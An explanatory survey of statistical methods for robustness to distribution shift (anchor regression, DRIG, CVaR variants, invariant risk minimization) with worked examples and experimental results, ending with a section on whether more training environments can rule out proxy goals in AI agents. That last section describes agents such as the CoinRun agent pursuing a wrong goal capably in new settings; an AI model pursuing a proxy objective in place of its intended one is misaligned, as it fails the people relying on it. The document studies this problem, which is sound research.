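Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example with one input X, a hidden variable H, and an anchor A that is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

X = A + H + noise

Y = X + 2H + noise

H and both noise terms have variance 1. Raising X by one raises Y by one, but H affects both, so ordinary regression overstates the effect of X. The error of the rule bX is (1 − b)A + (3 − b)H plus noise, and the objective works out to

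(3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + γ(1 − b)²

with its minimum at b = (4 + γ)/(2 + γ).

If a new environment replaces A with a fixed shift t, its mean squared error is the same expression with t² in place of γ. The objective for γ = 5 therefore equals the error under a shift of √5 ≈ 2.24, and smaller shifts can only give a lower error.

| γ | Coefficient b | Error, t = 0 | t = 1 (as in training) | t = 2.24 | t = 5 |
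|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 28.00 |
| 1 (ordinary regression) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 5.44 | 14.33 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.43 | 6.06 |
| ∞ (causal coefficient) | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The causal coefficient has the same error under any shift of X, but that error is high. With γ = 5, anchor regression has a lower error for every shift up to 3.46.

### Reading the guarantee off the formula

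The general theorem covers any number of inputs and hidden variables. Stack X, Y and H into one vector, and let the data follow

(X, Y, H) = B·(X, Y, H) + noise + M·A

where B contains the effects of the variables on each other and M contains the effects of the anchor. All variables have mean zero in the pooled data. In a new environment, a shift v takes the place of M·A, while B and the distribution of the noise stay the same. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, for every b, the objective equals the highest mean squared error over all shifts v in the set

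C_γ = { v : vvᵀ ⪯ γ · M·E[AAᵀ]·Mᵀ }

The symbol ⪯ compares the two sides in every direction. For any direction u, the squared shift (u·v)² can be at most γ times the average squared shift along u in training. If training had no shift along u, the right side is zero, so v can have no component along u. The set of allowed shifts is therefore an ellipsoid within the span of the training shifts. Its shape comes from the data and its size from γ. Because the limit applies to squared shifts, γ = 5 allows shifts up to √5 ≈ 2.24 times the typical (root-mean-square) training shift in each direction.

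The theorem is an equality, so minimizing the objective gives the linear rule with the lowest error under the worst shift in the set. A predictor's error in the worst environment of a stated set is called its *robust risk*.

### What anchor regression gives up

The theorem doesn't require a minimum number of environments. With one environment, the guarantee covers only the zero shift, so it is trivial. With two, it covers shifts along a single line. Each further environment can add a direction, but the guarantee for the earlier directions doesn't depend on it.

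Instrumental variables regression is much more demanding than anchor regression because it has two requirements that anchor regression doesn't. When the instruments are environments, there must be more environments than inputs, as Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023) point out in *Causality-oriented robustness*. The environments must also directly affect only the inputs, not the outcome or the hidden variables.

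In exchange, its coefficients are generally not causal. If the environments in the example shift the hidden variable instead, so that H = A + noise and X = H + noise, the best coefficient is (4 + 3γ)/(2 + γ). This is 2.33 for ordinary regression and 2.71 for γ = 5, so a larger penalty moves the coefficient further from the true effect of 1. That move helps prediction. If a new environment shifts H by 2.24, the error is 4.43 with a coefficient of 2.71 and 25 with the causal coefficient. Rothenhäusler and colleagues present a similar case, in which the causal coefficient predicts worse than ordinary regression for every size of shift.

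The user also has to choose γ, which means guessing how much stronger future shifts will be than past ones. If the data and the anchors are Gaussian, the objective with γ = 3.84 equals the 95th percentile of the error across environments. But this applies to new environments from the same source, where shifts stronger than those in training are rare.

### Choosing γ for hospitals

The largest application so far is by Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*. They used records of 400,000 intensive-care patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China, treating each database as an environment. They trained on six, leaving one out whenever it was the test case. They used the other three only for testing because these seemed most different. For example, one contains children, and another contains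 only patients with a suspected infection.

One task was to predict a patient's creatinine, a marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. With a suitable γ, linear anchor regression lowered the squared error by 1% to 3% on three of the nine databases, with smaller gains on two more. A version built from decision trees gained about 1% on four databases and 3% on the children's hospital. Londschien and colleagues also report that, for some targets, a model trained only on local data would need about twice as many patients to match the best anchor model as to match the model without the penalty. Local data still helped far more than the penalty in the hardest case, the children's hospital, where fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match the models trained on all six databases.

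These gains assume that one knows the right γ. The usual way to choose it is to leave out each training database in turn and see which value gives the best predictions on it. This selected values between 1 and 4, which suited the six similar databases but were too small for the three unusual ones. This is unsurprising, because the differences among the training hospitals don't show how different the next one will be. The best γ also depended on other settings. Making an ordinary penalty on large coefficients ten times as strong lowered the best γ by a factor of about ten, so it is hard to set γ from knowledge of the shifts alone.

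The tree-based version has no comparable guarantee, because the theorem relies on linearity. For yes-or-no outcomes such as kidney failure, the study used an idea from *Distributional Anchor Regression* (Kook, Sick and Bühlmann, 2021), which replaces the error with a more general residual that also works for ordered categories and for outcomes known only within a range.

### More directions from the same environments

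Anchor regression uses only the averages of the environments. If a second environment makes every input more variable but leaves all averages unchanged, anchor regression gives the same rule as ordinary regression for any value of γ.

Shen and colleagues use the changes in variance too. Their method, distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG), minimizes

R⁰(b) + γ · Σₑ ωₑ · (Rᵉ(b) − R⁰(b))

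where Rᵉ is the mean squared error in environment e, the weights ωₑ add up to one, and environment 0 is a reference with the smallest shifts. As before, γ = 1 gives ordinary regression on the pooled data. The guarantee also has the same form as before. The method minimizes the worst error over all random shifts v that satisfy

E[vvᵀ] ⪯ S⁰ + γ · Σₑ ωₑ · (Sᵉ − S⁰)

where v now includes the noise, and Sᵉ is the average of its outer product with itself in environment e. A change in variance increases Sᵉ just as a change in the mean does. If the environments differ only in their means, DRIG and anchor regression are the same method.

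With two environments, anchor regression can protect against stronger shifts only within a space of at most two dimensions. DRIG can protect against them in every direction if the second environment adds variation in every direction. Invariant-feature subspace recovery, which subtracts covariance matrices, can also work with two environments for a similar reason.

One of the paper's examples shows the difference with a single input, X. The true effect of X on Y is 2, but hidden confounding raises the regression coefficient to 2.5 in the reference environment. The second environment adds a random shift to X with mean 0.5 and variance 1, so the average squared shift is 1.25, of which the mean accounts for only 0.25. With γ = 5, anchor regression gives a coefficient of 2.24 and DRIG gives 2.12. In a new environment with an average squared shift of 5, the error is 1.10 for anchor regression and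 0.97 for DRIG, compared with 1.26 for ordinary regression on the pooled data and 1.00 for the causal coefficient.

DRIG needs a reference environment that varies least in every direction. If one hospital has more variable blood pressure and the other more variable heart rate, neither qualifies. Shen and colleagues also prove a version with a weaker condition. For very large γ, DRIG recovers the causal coefficients if the environments shift all the inputs sufficiently without directly shifting the outcome or the hidden variables.

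### Shifts that are large but rare

The ellipsoid of anchor regression reflects the *average* squared shift, so a large shift that occurs in only a few environments has little effect on it. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) gives an example with two inputs. In 90% of the environments, the first input shifts by 1 in either direction. In the remaining 10%, the second input shifts by 3. The average squared shift is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 along the first input and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 along the second, so the ellipsoid is a circle. It includes the rare shift only if 0.9γ is at least 9, so γ must be at least 10. The circle then includes shifts of 3 in the first input, three times as large as that input's shifts in training, and protecting against these reduces accuracy.

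Londschien therefore replaces the average in the penalty with a tail average, the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR):

minimize over b: Σₑ wₑ · (variance of the error in e) + γ · CVaR_α of the squared average errors

CVaR_α is the average over the worst fraction α of the environments. With α = 1, it is the ordinary average, which again gives anchor regression. If α is no larger than the share of the rarest environment, the protected set is √γ times the smallest convex shape that contains all the training shifts and their mirror images. This set contains every training shift when γ is at least 1. In the example, it is a diamond with corners at 1 and −1 on the first axis and at 3 and −3 on the second.

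The example is simple enough to solve by hand, with these mean squared errors:

| Method | Common environments | Rare environments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 4 | 3.45 | 2.70 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 10 | 3.68 | 2.74 |
| CVaR version, α = 0.1, γ = 1 | 3.45 | 2.45 |

The CVaR version is as accurate as anchor regression with γ = 4 in the common environments, and more accurate in the rare ones.

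GroupDRO directly minimizes the error in the worst environment. But that error can be high because the environment's outcomes are noisy, and no choice of b can remove that noise. The CVaR penalty instead depends only on the average error in each environment, which reflects the shift.

The CVaR version's gain over anchor regression depends on the shape of the shifts. If they are Gaussian, it gives the same rule as anchor regression with a larger γ, but with more sampling error. It can also place a small, noisy environment in the worst tenth by chance, because the estimate of an environment's squared average error is too high by the error variance divided by the number of samples.

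Londschien tried the method on New York taxi fares, training on six million trips from July 2019, with 261 pickup zones as environments, and testing on data from April 2020, during the pandemic. Lowering α and γ together reduced the error in the worst tenth of the zones while the average error stayed about the same. This held for linear models, decision trees and a neural network, although the theorem covers only the linear case. A rare shift still has to occur in at least one training environment, and the protected set still lies within the space that the training shifts span.

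### Shifts in directions that training did not show

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, ask what is possible outside that space. In their model, each environment adds a shift to the inputs:

X = shift + η

Y = β·X + ξ

The coefficients β and the joint distribution of the noise terms η and ξ are the same in every environment. The noise terms may be correlated because of hidden confounding. The shift has mean μₑ and covariance Σₑ in environment e and is zero in a reference environment.

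Training reveals β by comparison between environments. Take the average of X·Y in environment e and subtract the same average in the reference environment. The noise contributes equally to both, so the difference is

(Σₑ + μₑμₑᵀ)·β

This determines β only along directions in which environment e shifted. Let S be the span of these directions over all environments. Adding any vector perpendicular to S to β does not change the means or covariances of the training data, as long as the correlation between η and ξ changes to compensate.

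The robust risk then depends on which β is the true one. Kostin and colleagues define the *worst-case robust risk* as the highest error over all permitted shifts and all coefficients that fit the training data. This would be infinite without some limit on β, so they assume that its length is at most C. Let β_S be the known part of β. The unknown part then has a length of at most C_ker = √(C² − ‖β_S‖²), and the worst-case robust risk of a rule b is

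γ′·(C_ker + ‖b_new‖)² + γ·(β_S − b)ᵀM(β_S − b) + error in the reference environment

The second term is the familiar penalty for shifts in seen directions. The matrix M contains the strengths of those shifts. In the first term, which is new, b_new is the part of b along the new directions, and γ′ is the largest squared shift in those directions.

Suppose a model has two uncorrelated inputs, X₁ and X₂, and the training environments shift only X₁. X₂ has variance 1, and regression gives it a weight of 0.5 in every environment. That weight could be the true effect of X₂, or it could be the sum of a true effect of −1 and a confounding bias of 1.5. The training data would look the same in both cases. Since the weight doesn't change between environments, comparing environments gives no reason to reject X₂.

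If C_ker = 1, the true effect of X₂ can be anywhere from −1 to 1. Suppose a new environment shifts X₂ by s. The prediction of a rule that gives X₂ a weight of 0.5 rises by 0.5s, while the outcome may fall by s, so the gap of 1.5s adds 2.25s² to the squared error. A rule that ignores X₂ can be wrong by at most s, which adds s². The two worst-case errors therefore grow linearly in γ′ = s², with slopes of 2.25 and 1, and doubling the shift quadruples the added error.

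Ignoring X₂ raises the error in the reference environment by 0.25, because X₂ is useful as long as nothing shifts it. The table shows how much the worst-case error, with X₁ unshifted, exceeds the lowest possible error in the reference environment.

| Largest shift of X₂ | γ′ | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0 | Best weight | Error with best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
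| 0.71 | 0.5 | 1.13 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 9.00 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The best weight falls as γ′ grows and is zero from γ′ = 0.5 onwards. Kostin and colleagues prove that, in general, if shifts in new directions can be large enough, the best rule ignores those directions entirely. Its worst-case error still grows with slope C_ker², and no method with only the training data can do better.

In this example, anchor regression gives X₂ a weight of 0.5 for every γ, because its penalty affects only the weight on X₁. Its worst-case error therefore grows as fast as ordinary regression's. DRIG has the same problem when no environment changes the mean or variance of X₂.

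### How many environments cover every direction

The unknown part of β disappears only if S is the whole input space, which means that the sum of Σₑ + μₑμₑᵀ over the training environments has full rank. If the environments differ only in their means, the linear count applies again, with the number of inputs d in place of d_s, so we need at least d + 1 environments. Two environments are enough if the second adds variation in every direction.

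Identifying β requires full rank, but some guarantees do not. If all future shifts lie within S, as anchor regression assumes, the robust risk is known even with two environments. The number of environments matters to the extent that future shifts may go outside S. The learner can use the data to estimate S and see which directions are missing, but not to determine whether future environments will shift along them or what value of C is safe to assume.

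### Simulations and gene expression

Kostin and colleagues simulated data with 15 inputs and seven environments, a reference and six with random mean shifts. The shifts spanned a six-dimensional space S and left nine dimensions unseen, so full identification would have taken 16 environments. From the coefficients that fit the training data, they chose the ones least favourable to a learner that relies on the unseen directions.

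When the test shifts stayed within S, the error of anchor regression levelled off as the shifts became stronger, while that of ordinary regression kept rising. When the test also included shifts in two unseen directions, the errors of all methods rose linearly with γ′, but those of anchor regression and ordinary regression rose much more steeply than that of the rule that minimizes the worst-case robust risk. Its error stayed close to the theoretical minimum, though the rule was given the true value of γ′.

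Another test used measurements of gene activity in single human cells, where each experiment suppresses one gene. The task was to predict the activity of each of 28 always-active genes from the three genes most strongly related to it. The training data were 10,691 undisturbed cells and only 20 cells in which one of the three input genes was suppressed. In the test data, 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the cells came from experiments on the other two input genes, which produced shifts absent from training. The results are averages over the 28 targets and the three choices of training experiment.

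Anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest errors when there were no unseen shifts, but they were already worse than ordinary regression when the share of unseen shifts was 33%. The rule based on the worst-case robust risk did best when there were unseen shifts. Its lead grew with their share, and its error changed relatively little as the shifts became stronger. Anchor regression and DRIG used γ = 50. A smaller γ would have brought them closer to ordinary regression, which would have helped with the unseen shifts but weakened their protection against the seen ones.

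## What have experiments shown about invariance methods with few environments?

Experiments match the theoretical counts when the data come from the models the theory assumes. On images and text, two environments have often been enough to remove a single planted shortcut, but the result also depends on how much the environments differ, how training enforces invariance, and how researchers choose the penalty weight. On datasets with natural environments, invariance methods have not consistently beaten ERM.

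### The original IRM experiments

Arjovsky and colleagues simulated a larger version of the regression example at the start, with ten invariant and ten spurious inputs. The three training environments had noise strengths of 0.2, 2 and 5, with 1,000 samples each. The eight variants differed in whether a hidden variable influenced the others, whether the learner received the inputs directly or only as mixtures, and which noise terms changed between environments. In most variants, IRM's errors in the weights were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. Invariant causal prediction gave the spurious inputs little weight, but it also rejected most of the true causes. Three environments are far fewer than the 11 that the linear count requires for ten spurious dimensions, but here a single noise setting changes all the spurious relations at once.

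The same paper introduced Colored MNIST, in which a network has to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The experimenters first flip 25% of the labels at random, so shape predicts the label in only 75% of the pictures. They then colour each digit red or green according to its resulting label, but use the wrong colour with probability 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other, and 0.9 in the test environment. Colour alone therefore predicts the label correctly an average of 85% of the time in training and 10% of the time at test.

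| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

Two environments could be enough because colour is a single spurious dimension, so d_s + 1 is two. When shape and colour point to different labels, shape is right 43% of the time in the first training environment and 25% in the second, so no rule that combines them is optimal in both. Shape alone is right 75% of the time in each. Arjovsky and colleagues suspected that two environments are enough for problems of this kind, where only the invariant features give the same average label in both.

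IRM would have failed if the shortcut had been slightly more complex. Suppose each picture had two coloured patches that match the label independently of each other. The first patch matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, and the second patch has the opposite rates. For each label, the number of patches that indicate a given class then has the same distribution in both environments, so IRM would accept a rule that follows the patches when they agree and uses shape when they disagree. This rule is right for 91.5% of the training pictures, but for only 14.5% in an environment where each patch matches the label 10% of the time.

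### Choosing the settings without test data

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ERM with IRM and seven other methods on seven image datasets with two to five training environments each. They gave every method the same number of random trials to find good settings, and trained 45,900 networks in total. No method beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one point under any of the three procedures they tested for choosing among the trials.

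| Data used to choose the settings | Colored MNIST: ERM | Colored MNIST: IRM | All seven datasets: ERM | All seven datasets: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Each training environment left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Examples from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

The Colored MNIST figures are averages over three tests, each with a different environment held out, so they are not comparable with the original 66.9%.

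An invariance method may fail to beat ERM because there are too few environments, the environments are too similar, the optimizer handles the penalty badly, or the researchers chose poor settings. The benchmark isolates the effect of the choice of settings. The first and last rows of the table draw on the same random searches, but IRM's accuracy on Colored MNIST differs by 18 points between them. The searches had produced networks that relied less on colour, but the usual validation procedure did not pick them.

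In the original split, validation on held-out pictures from the two training environments favours settings that enforce invariance weakly, because a colour rule is right 85% of the time on these pictures and a shape rule 75%. Holding out one of the two environments for validation is no better, because IRM then trains on a single environment, where its constraint excludes nothing. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) also attributes much of the poor performance on this benchmark to spurious correlations in the validation data. Choosing settings with test data is not a realistic solution, since a learner that has labelled examples from the new environment could train on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard a method as incomplete if it lacks a procedure for choosing its settings.

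The benchmark is weaker evidence about the number of environments. Only one of its seven datasets, Colored MNIST, has environments built to change how the image relates to the label. The environments in the other six differ in things like drawing style or camera location, and a given image would probably have the same label in all of them. Arjovsky and colleagues had expected ERM to do well in such cases, so an invariance penalty may have little to remove.

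### Varying the number of environments

Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, tested the effect of the number of environments more directly. They built three small linear problems, each with a second version in which the learner sees only mixtures of the features. The standard setup had five invariant dimensions, five spurious dimensions and three environments with 10,000 examples each. At test time, they shuffled the spurious features between examples, so that a predictor relying on them would do badly. They chose all settings using only data from the training environments.

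They then varied the number of environments from two to ten and, separately, the number of spurious dimensions. The table gives the results for IRMv1.

| Problem | What changes between environments | Two to ten environments, five spurious dimensions | More spurious dimensions, three environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on causes and effects | Strength of the noise | Close to the best possible error | No loss |
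| Cows and camels | How often each animal appears on its usual background | Worse than ERM | Error rises up to five dimensions |
| Random spurious means | Mean of every spurious feature | Close to the best possible error from about six environments | Error rises |

The problem with random means closely resembles the Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, and the result matches their count of d_s + 1 environments. With three environments, IRMv1 misclassified 48% to 49% of the test examples, which is about the same as ERM and close to chance. Mixing the features did not change its error. Wang and colleagues later ran subspace recovery on the same family of tests and found a similar threshold when the variances were equal.

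In the regression problem, three environments are enough however many spurious dimensions there are, for the same reason as in the original simulation. The two problems have the same standard numbers of environments and dimensions, so their different results must come from how the environments differ.

Invariance methods fail on the cow problem for another reason. Two environments should be enough by the linear count, because all five background features depend on one hidden variable, grass or sand. But the animal features are 100 times smaller than the background features, so a classifier that uses only the animal needs very large weights, which gradient descent is slow to reach. Aubin and colleagues also point out that a predictor can have zero training error using the background alone, and a penalty based on training error may then accept it. Adding environments does not solve either problem.

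Recent image experiments also vary the number of environments, but with less control. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* compares one to six environments but trains ordinary classifiers, so its mostly favourable results concern ERM. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* adds environments while keeping the training budget fixed, and finds that test accuracy first rises and then falls. The paper attributes the fall to there being fewer features that are invariant across all environments. Its proposed method, which requires invariance only within groups of environments, held up better as the number grew. But under a fixed budget, adding environments also leaves less training for each one, which could explain part of the decline. In both papers, adding environments also adds variety, so the effects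 of number and diversity can't be separated.

### Two environments that differ more or less

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* isolates the effect of environment diversity by keeping the number of environments at two while moving their noise strengths closer together. The task is a regression with five causal and five spurious inputs, where the correct weight is 1 for each causal input and 0 for each spurious one. The table gives the mean squared errors of the learned weights, with the paper's own method in the last two columns.

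| Noise strengths | IRMv1, causal weights | IRMv1, spurious weights | Extrapolation, causal weights | Extrapolation, spurious weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42 | 0.69 | 1.01 | 0.56 |

In the last row, IRMv1 has a larger error in the weights of the causal inputs than a rule that ignored those inputs, which would have an error of 1. The results in the first row varied widely between runs.

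The extrapolation method simulates environments that differ more than the real ones. It computes a penalty for each environment, gives the largest one a weight above 1, and can give the others negative weights. With two environments, for example, it might minimize twice the larger penalty minus the smaller one. The method improved the weights in every row, but it recovered less than a third of the lost accuracy when the environments were most alike.

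It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from extrapolation, because the method changes the penalty too. IRMv1 averages the slope of the loss over an environment and then squares it, so the positive and negative slopes of single examples can cancel. The new penalty squares each example's slope before averaging, so the slopes can't cancel, and even the correct rule has a non-zero penalty when the target is noisy. In this simulation, that penalty is 0.8 at a noise strength of 0.2 and 80 at a strength of 2.

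On images, the gains were smaller. A second version of the method, which penalizes the variance of the penalties across environments, raised IRMv1's test accuracy on Colored MNIST from 64.7% to 68.1%. On PACS, it reached 75.9%, compared with 75.5% for IRMv1 and 76.7% for ERM. On VLCS, a collection of photographs from four sources, it and IRMv1 both reached 58.4%, compared with 57.7% for ERM. Extrapolation can only exaggerate differences that the environments already show.

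### Text classifiers with planted shortcuts

The November 2026 study by Grunenwald and colleagues, which also ran the actor-name experiment, gives the strongest recent support for IRM with two environments. It covers helpful and unhelpful book reviews, four topics of news articles, and two film genres. In each dataset, the experimenters created a shortcut in three ways:

- They inserted a neutral word that usually matched the label.
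- They made a hidden variable influence both the label and a feature of the text.
- They kept more of the texts in which some feature happened to match the label.

In the first and third cases, the shortcut matched the label in 70% of the texts in one training environment and 90% in the other. The test environment reversed the shortcut. IRM beat ERM in all nine combinations, by 7 to 58 percentage points. The largest gain was for inserted words in film descriptions, where accuracy rose from 15% to 73%. On data like the training data, however, IRM was 2 to 12 points less accurate than ERM.

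The study also varied the gap between the two environments while keeping the average strength of the shortcut the same. A small gap was often enough for IRM to start discarding the shortcut, and accuracy tended to rise as the gap widened. This seems more encouraging than the regression results above, but the book reviews provided 40,000 examples per environment. With that much data, if a shortcut matches the label about 85% of the time, a difference of one percentage point between environments is four standard errors.

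A more realistic test used short biographies. Gender already predicted profession in the original data, but the experimenters resampled the biographies so that this association held in 99% of cases in one training environment and 80% in the other. When the test data reversed the association, IRM raised average accuracy over ten pairs of professions from 43% to 79%. For attorneys and paralegals, accuracy rose from 8% to only 47%.

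How the environments are chosen probably matters. Grunenwald and colleagues describe an earlier study of sentence pairs in which IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text, and more when researchers built the environments to vary a known bias. The favourable results therefore apply when someone already knows the shortcut and can vary its strength. They also come from a linear classifier on top of a frozen language model, so they don't show what happens when the whole network is trained.

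Another reservation is that the experimenters chose the penalty weight, λ = 100, after comparing accuracies on data with the reversed shortcut, which a learner in a new environment wouldn't have. This is unlikely to explain the result for the inserted words, since IRM beat ERM by a wide margin at most of the values they tried. The hidden-variable case is less clear. According to the paper, IRM was consistently better during this search, but in its table of results ERM has the higher accuracy in every hidden-variable case, for all four values of λ. Those figures are averages over different shortcut strengths, which may be why they disagree with the main results.

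### The same environments, a different optimizer

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, kept the same environments and changed only how training enforces the IRMv1 constraint. With the usual penalty, the weight λ has to grow without limit to enforce the constraint exactly, which makes training unstable. The *augmented Lagrangian method* adds a second term that accumulates the remaining violation from step to step, so a moderate λ is enough.

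The experiments used three tasks: Colored MNIST, a variant of it with 10% label noise and different colour rates, and a set of wave patterns in which shape is invariant and texture is spurious. Each task had two training environments. The oracle in the table is ERM trained on data whose spurious feature is unrelated to the label.

| Test accuracy | ERM | IRMv1, usual penalty | IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | Oracle |
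|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 25% label noise | 10% | 23% | 66% | 74% |
| Colored MNIST, 10% label noise | 80% | 52% | 91% | 94% |
| Shape and texture | 50% | 52% | 77% | 86% |

On standard Colored MNIST, changing only the optimizer makes a 43-point difference. Training with the usual penalty often led to a useless solution in which all outputs are close to zero. Having too few environments cannot explain this failure, because the same two were enough with the other optimizer. The usual penalty can also work, and it reached 66.9% in the original experiment, but only with suitable settings.

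A better optimizer does not help if the penalty is low for the wrong predictors. In the Colored MNIST runs of *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, IRMv1's penalty was almost zero by the end of training, but its test results were worse than those of the modified methods, whose penalties stayed higher. Optimization had succeeded, so the remaining problem was the penalty or the training data. Xiao and Madhyastha (2021), in *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation*, found that even in the linear case, small changes to the optimal regressor can make IRMv1 generalize worse than ERM.

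Memorization can also produce a low penalty, as it did in Wald and colleagues' simulations. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) discusses the hypothesis that networks quickly learn a simple pattern that fits most training examples, such as using grass to recognize cows, and memorize the exceptions.

Accuracy can also make IRM look more invariant than it is. In a simplified version of Colored MNIST with one input for shape and one for colour, any linear rule that gives shape more weight than colour classifies every example the same way as a rule that uses shape alone. The loss still differs, because colour affects how confident the predictions are. With 10% label noise, IRMv1 with the better optimizer was only three points less accurate than the oracle, but its test loss was 0.47, compared with the oracle's 0.24. This setting is close to Kamath and colleagues' two-bit example, where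 practical IRM accepts rules that use both inputs. Huh and Baidya therefore recommend reporting the loss as well as the accuracy.

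## What do these counts say about ruling out proxy objectives?

The counts apply to a proxy objective only if it behaves like a spurious feature in training. For that, the intended goal must be a function of features the system can represent, the proxy's relation to the reward must vary between training environments, and the reward must be correct where the proxy and the goal disagree. Even then, we can't tell from a theorem about predictors which goal an agent pursues, because training scores only the agent's behavior.

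### From features to goals

Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent so that its actions earn more reward. In CoinRun, the video game in which agents learned to run right instead of collecting the coin, the only reward is 10 for touching the coin. The reward can be written as a weighted sum of two features, "touches the coin" and "reaches the right-hand end". If the coin is always at the right-hand end, the two features have the same value, so the weights (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5) all predict the reward perfectly. Once some levels have the coin elsewhere, only (10, 0) does. Touching the coin is the invariant feature, reaching the right-hand end is the spurious one, and each rule for placing coins defines an environment.

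This translation works only if the network has a feature for the coin. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *The Inner Alignment Problem*, point out that a network may be unable to represent the intended goal exactly. It can then learn only an approximation, however many environments it trains on.

Adding training environments doesn't rule out a proxy objective if the proxy and the goal have the same optimal behaviour in all of them. A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) covers two objectives that have the same optimal policies in every training situation. An agent that capably pursues the wrong objective everywhere behaves optimally in training under both, so a training process that may return any capable agent with optimal training behaviour may return this one. The agent then fails in any new situation where the best policies for the wrong objective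 are poor ones for the right objective. For example, *CoinRun* (2023) describes agents that trained on 100,000 different levels, which amount to a single environment for telling the coin from the right-hand end because the coin was always there.

The reward also has to be correct in environments where the proxy and the intended objective differ. If human raters prefer longer answers even when shorter ones are better, length has the same relation to the reward in every environment, and an invariance method will keep length as a feature.

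### Behaviour does not identify the goal

Training can fail to separate two goals even when the training set contains enough information to tell them apart. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends only on the lamp. A model that predicts reward could learn from the delay that the lamp matters and the button doesn't. But an agent that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes lamplight both press the button as often as they can, so training cannot select between them. Separating them requires a level where the button is broken and another switch turns on the lamp. A count of the environments a predictor needs can therefore be too low for an agent.

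Behaviour in new levels is also hard to interpret. Watching the trained agent play *CoinRun* showed that it ran past the coin, but it still got the coin in 59.13% of levels with randomly placed coins, which could look like partial success. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Even "move right" is an inference from behaviour. Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour it over "move to a tall wall that faces left", which fits the same runs. They also found that the part of the agent that chooses actions, the actor, had learned a direction as its proxy, while the part that estimates future reward, the critic, had learned a location. A theorem about how the critic predicts reward would therefore not have described the goal that the actor pursued.

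### Two ways of counting proxies

Suppose the possible proxies are all the weighted sums of d_s spurious features. A linear method needs more than d_s environments to exclude this continuous space, because with d_s or fewer, some weighted sum can always look invariant.

The count is very different for a finite list of N candidate proxies, fixed before training. Suppose each training environment is an independent random draw and exposes any given proxy with a probability of at least p, where "exposes" means that the data from this environment rule the proxy out. The earlier bound for choosing among N classifiers then applies, with p in place of the 5% failure rate. The chance that at least one of the N proxies survives E environments is at most

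N · (1 − p)^E ≤ N · e^(−pE)

To keep it below δ, we need

E ≥ (1/p) · ln(N/δ)

For a million candidates, p = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, N/δ is 10⁸, its natural logarithm is 18.42, and E must be at least 184.2, so 185 environments are enough. Using 0.9^E directly instead of the exponential bound lowers this to 175. The calculation holds whether or not the candidates resemble each other, but only if the environments are drawn independently.

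| Candidates N | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 116 | 1,152 | 11,513 |
| 1,000,000 | 185 | 1,843 | 18,421 |
| 10¹² | 323 | 3,224 | 32,237 |

Making the list a million times as long raises the count by only 75%, while a tenfold drop in p raises it tenfold. The count therefore depends much more on the assumption about p than on the length of the list.

The two counts differ because of when the proxy is chosen. With two spurious features and two environments, one weighted sum of the features nearly always passes the invariance test, but which one depends on the environments. A list of proxies written in advance would almost never contain it, but training searches a continuous space of weights after the environments are fixed, so it can find the combination that passes.

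The count still grows in proportion to d_s if we turn the continuous space into a list. With ten possible values for each weight, there are 10^(d_s) candidates, so ln N is about 2.3·d_s. The logarithmic count is useful only if something restricts the system to far fewer goals than 10^(d_s). Hubinger and colleagues add that more complex environments offer more variables that could serve as proxies. Richer training environments can therefore lengthen the list, which raises the number of environments needed only slightly, or add spurious dimensions, each of which requires one more environment for a linear method.

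### Randomizing the coin

In the first experiments on this question, Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents on CoinRun, varying how often the coin was out of its usual place. Goal misgeneralization (capable pursuit of the wrong goal in new levels) became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and more randomization reduced it further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) placed the coin at random within only the rightmost 20% of the level during training, and the agent still learned to find coins anywhere.

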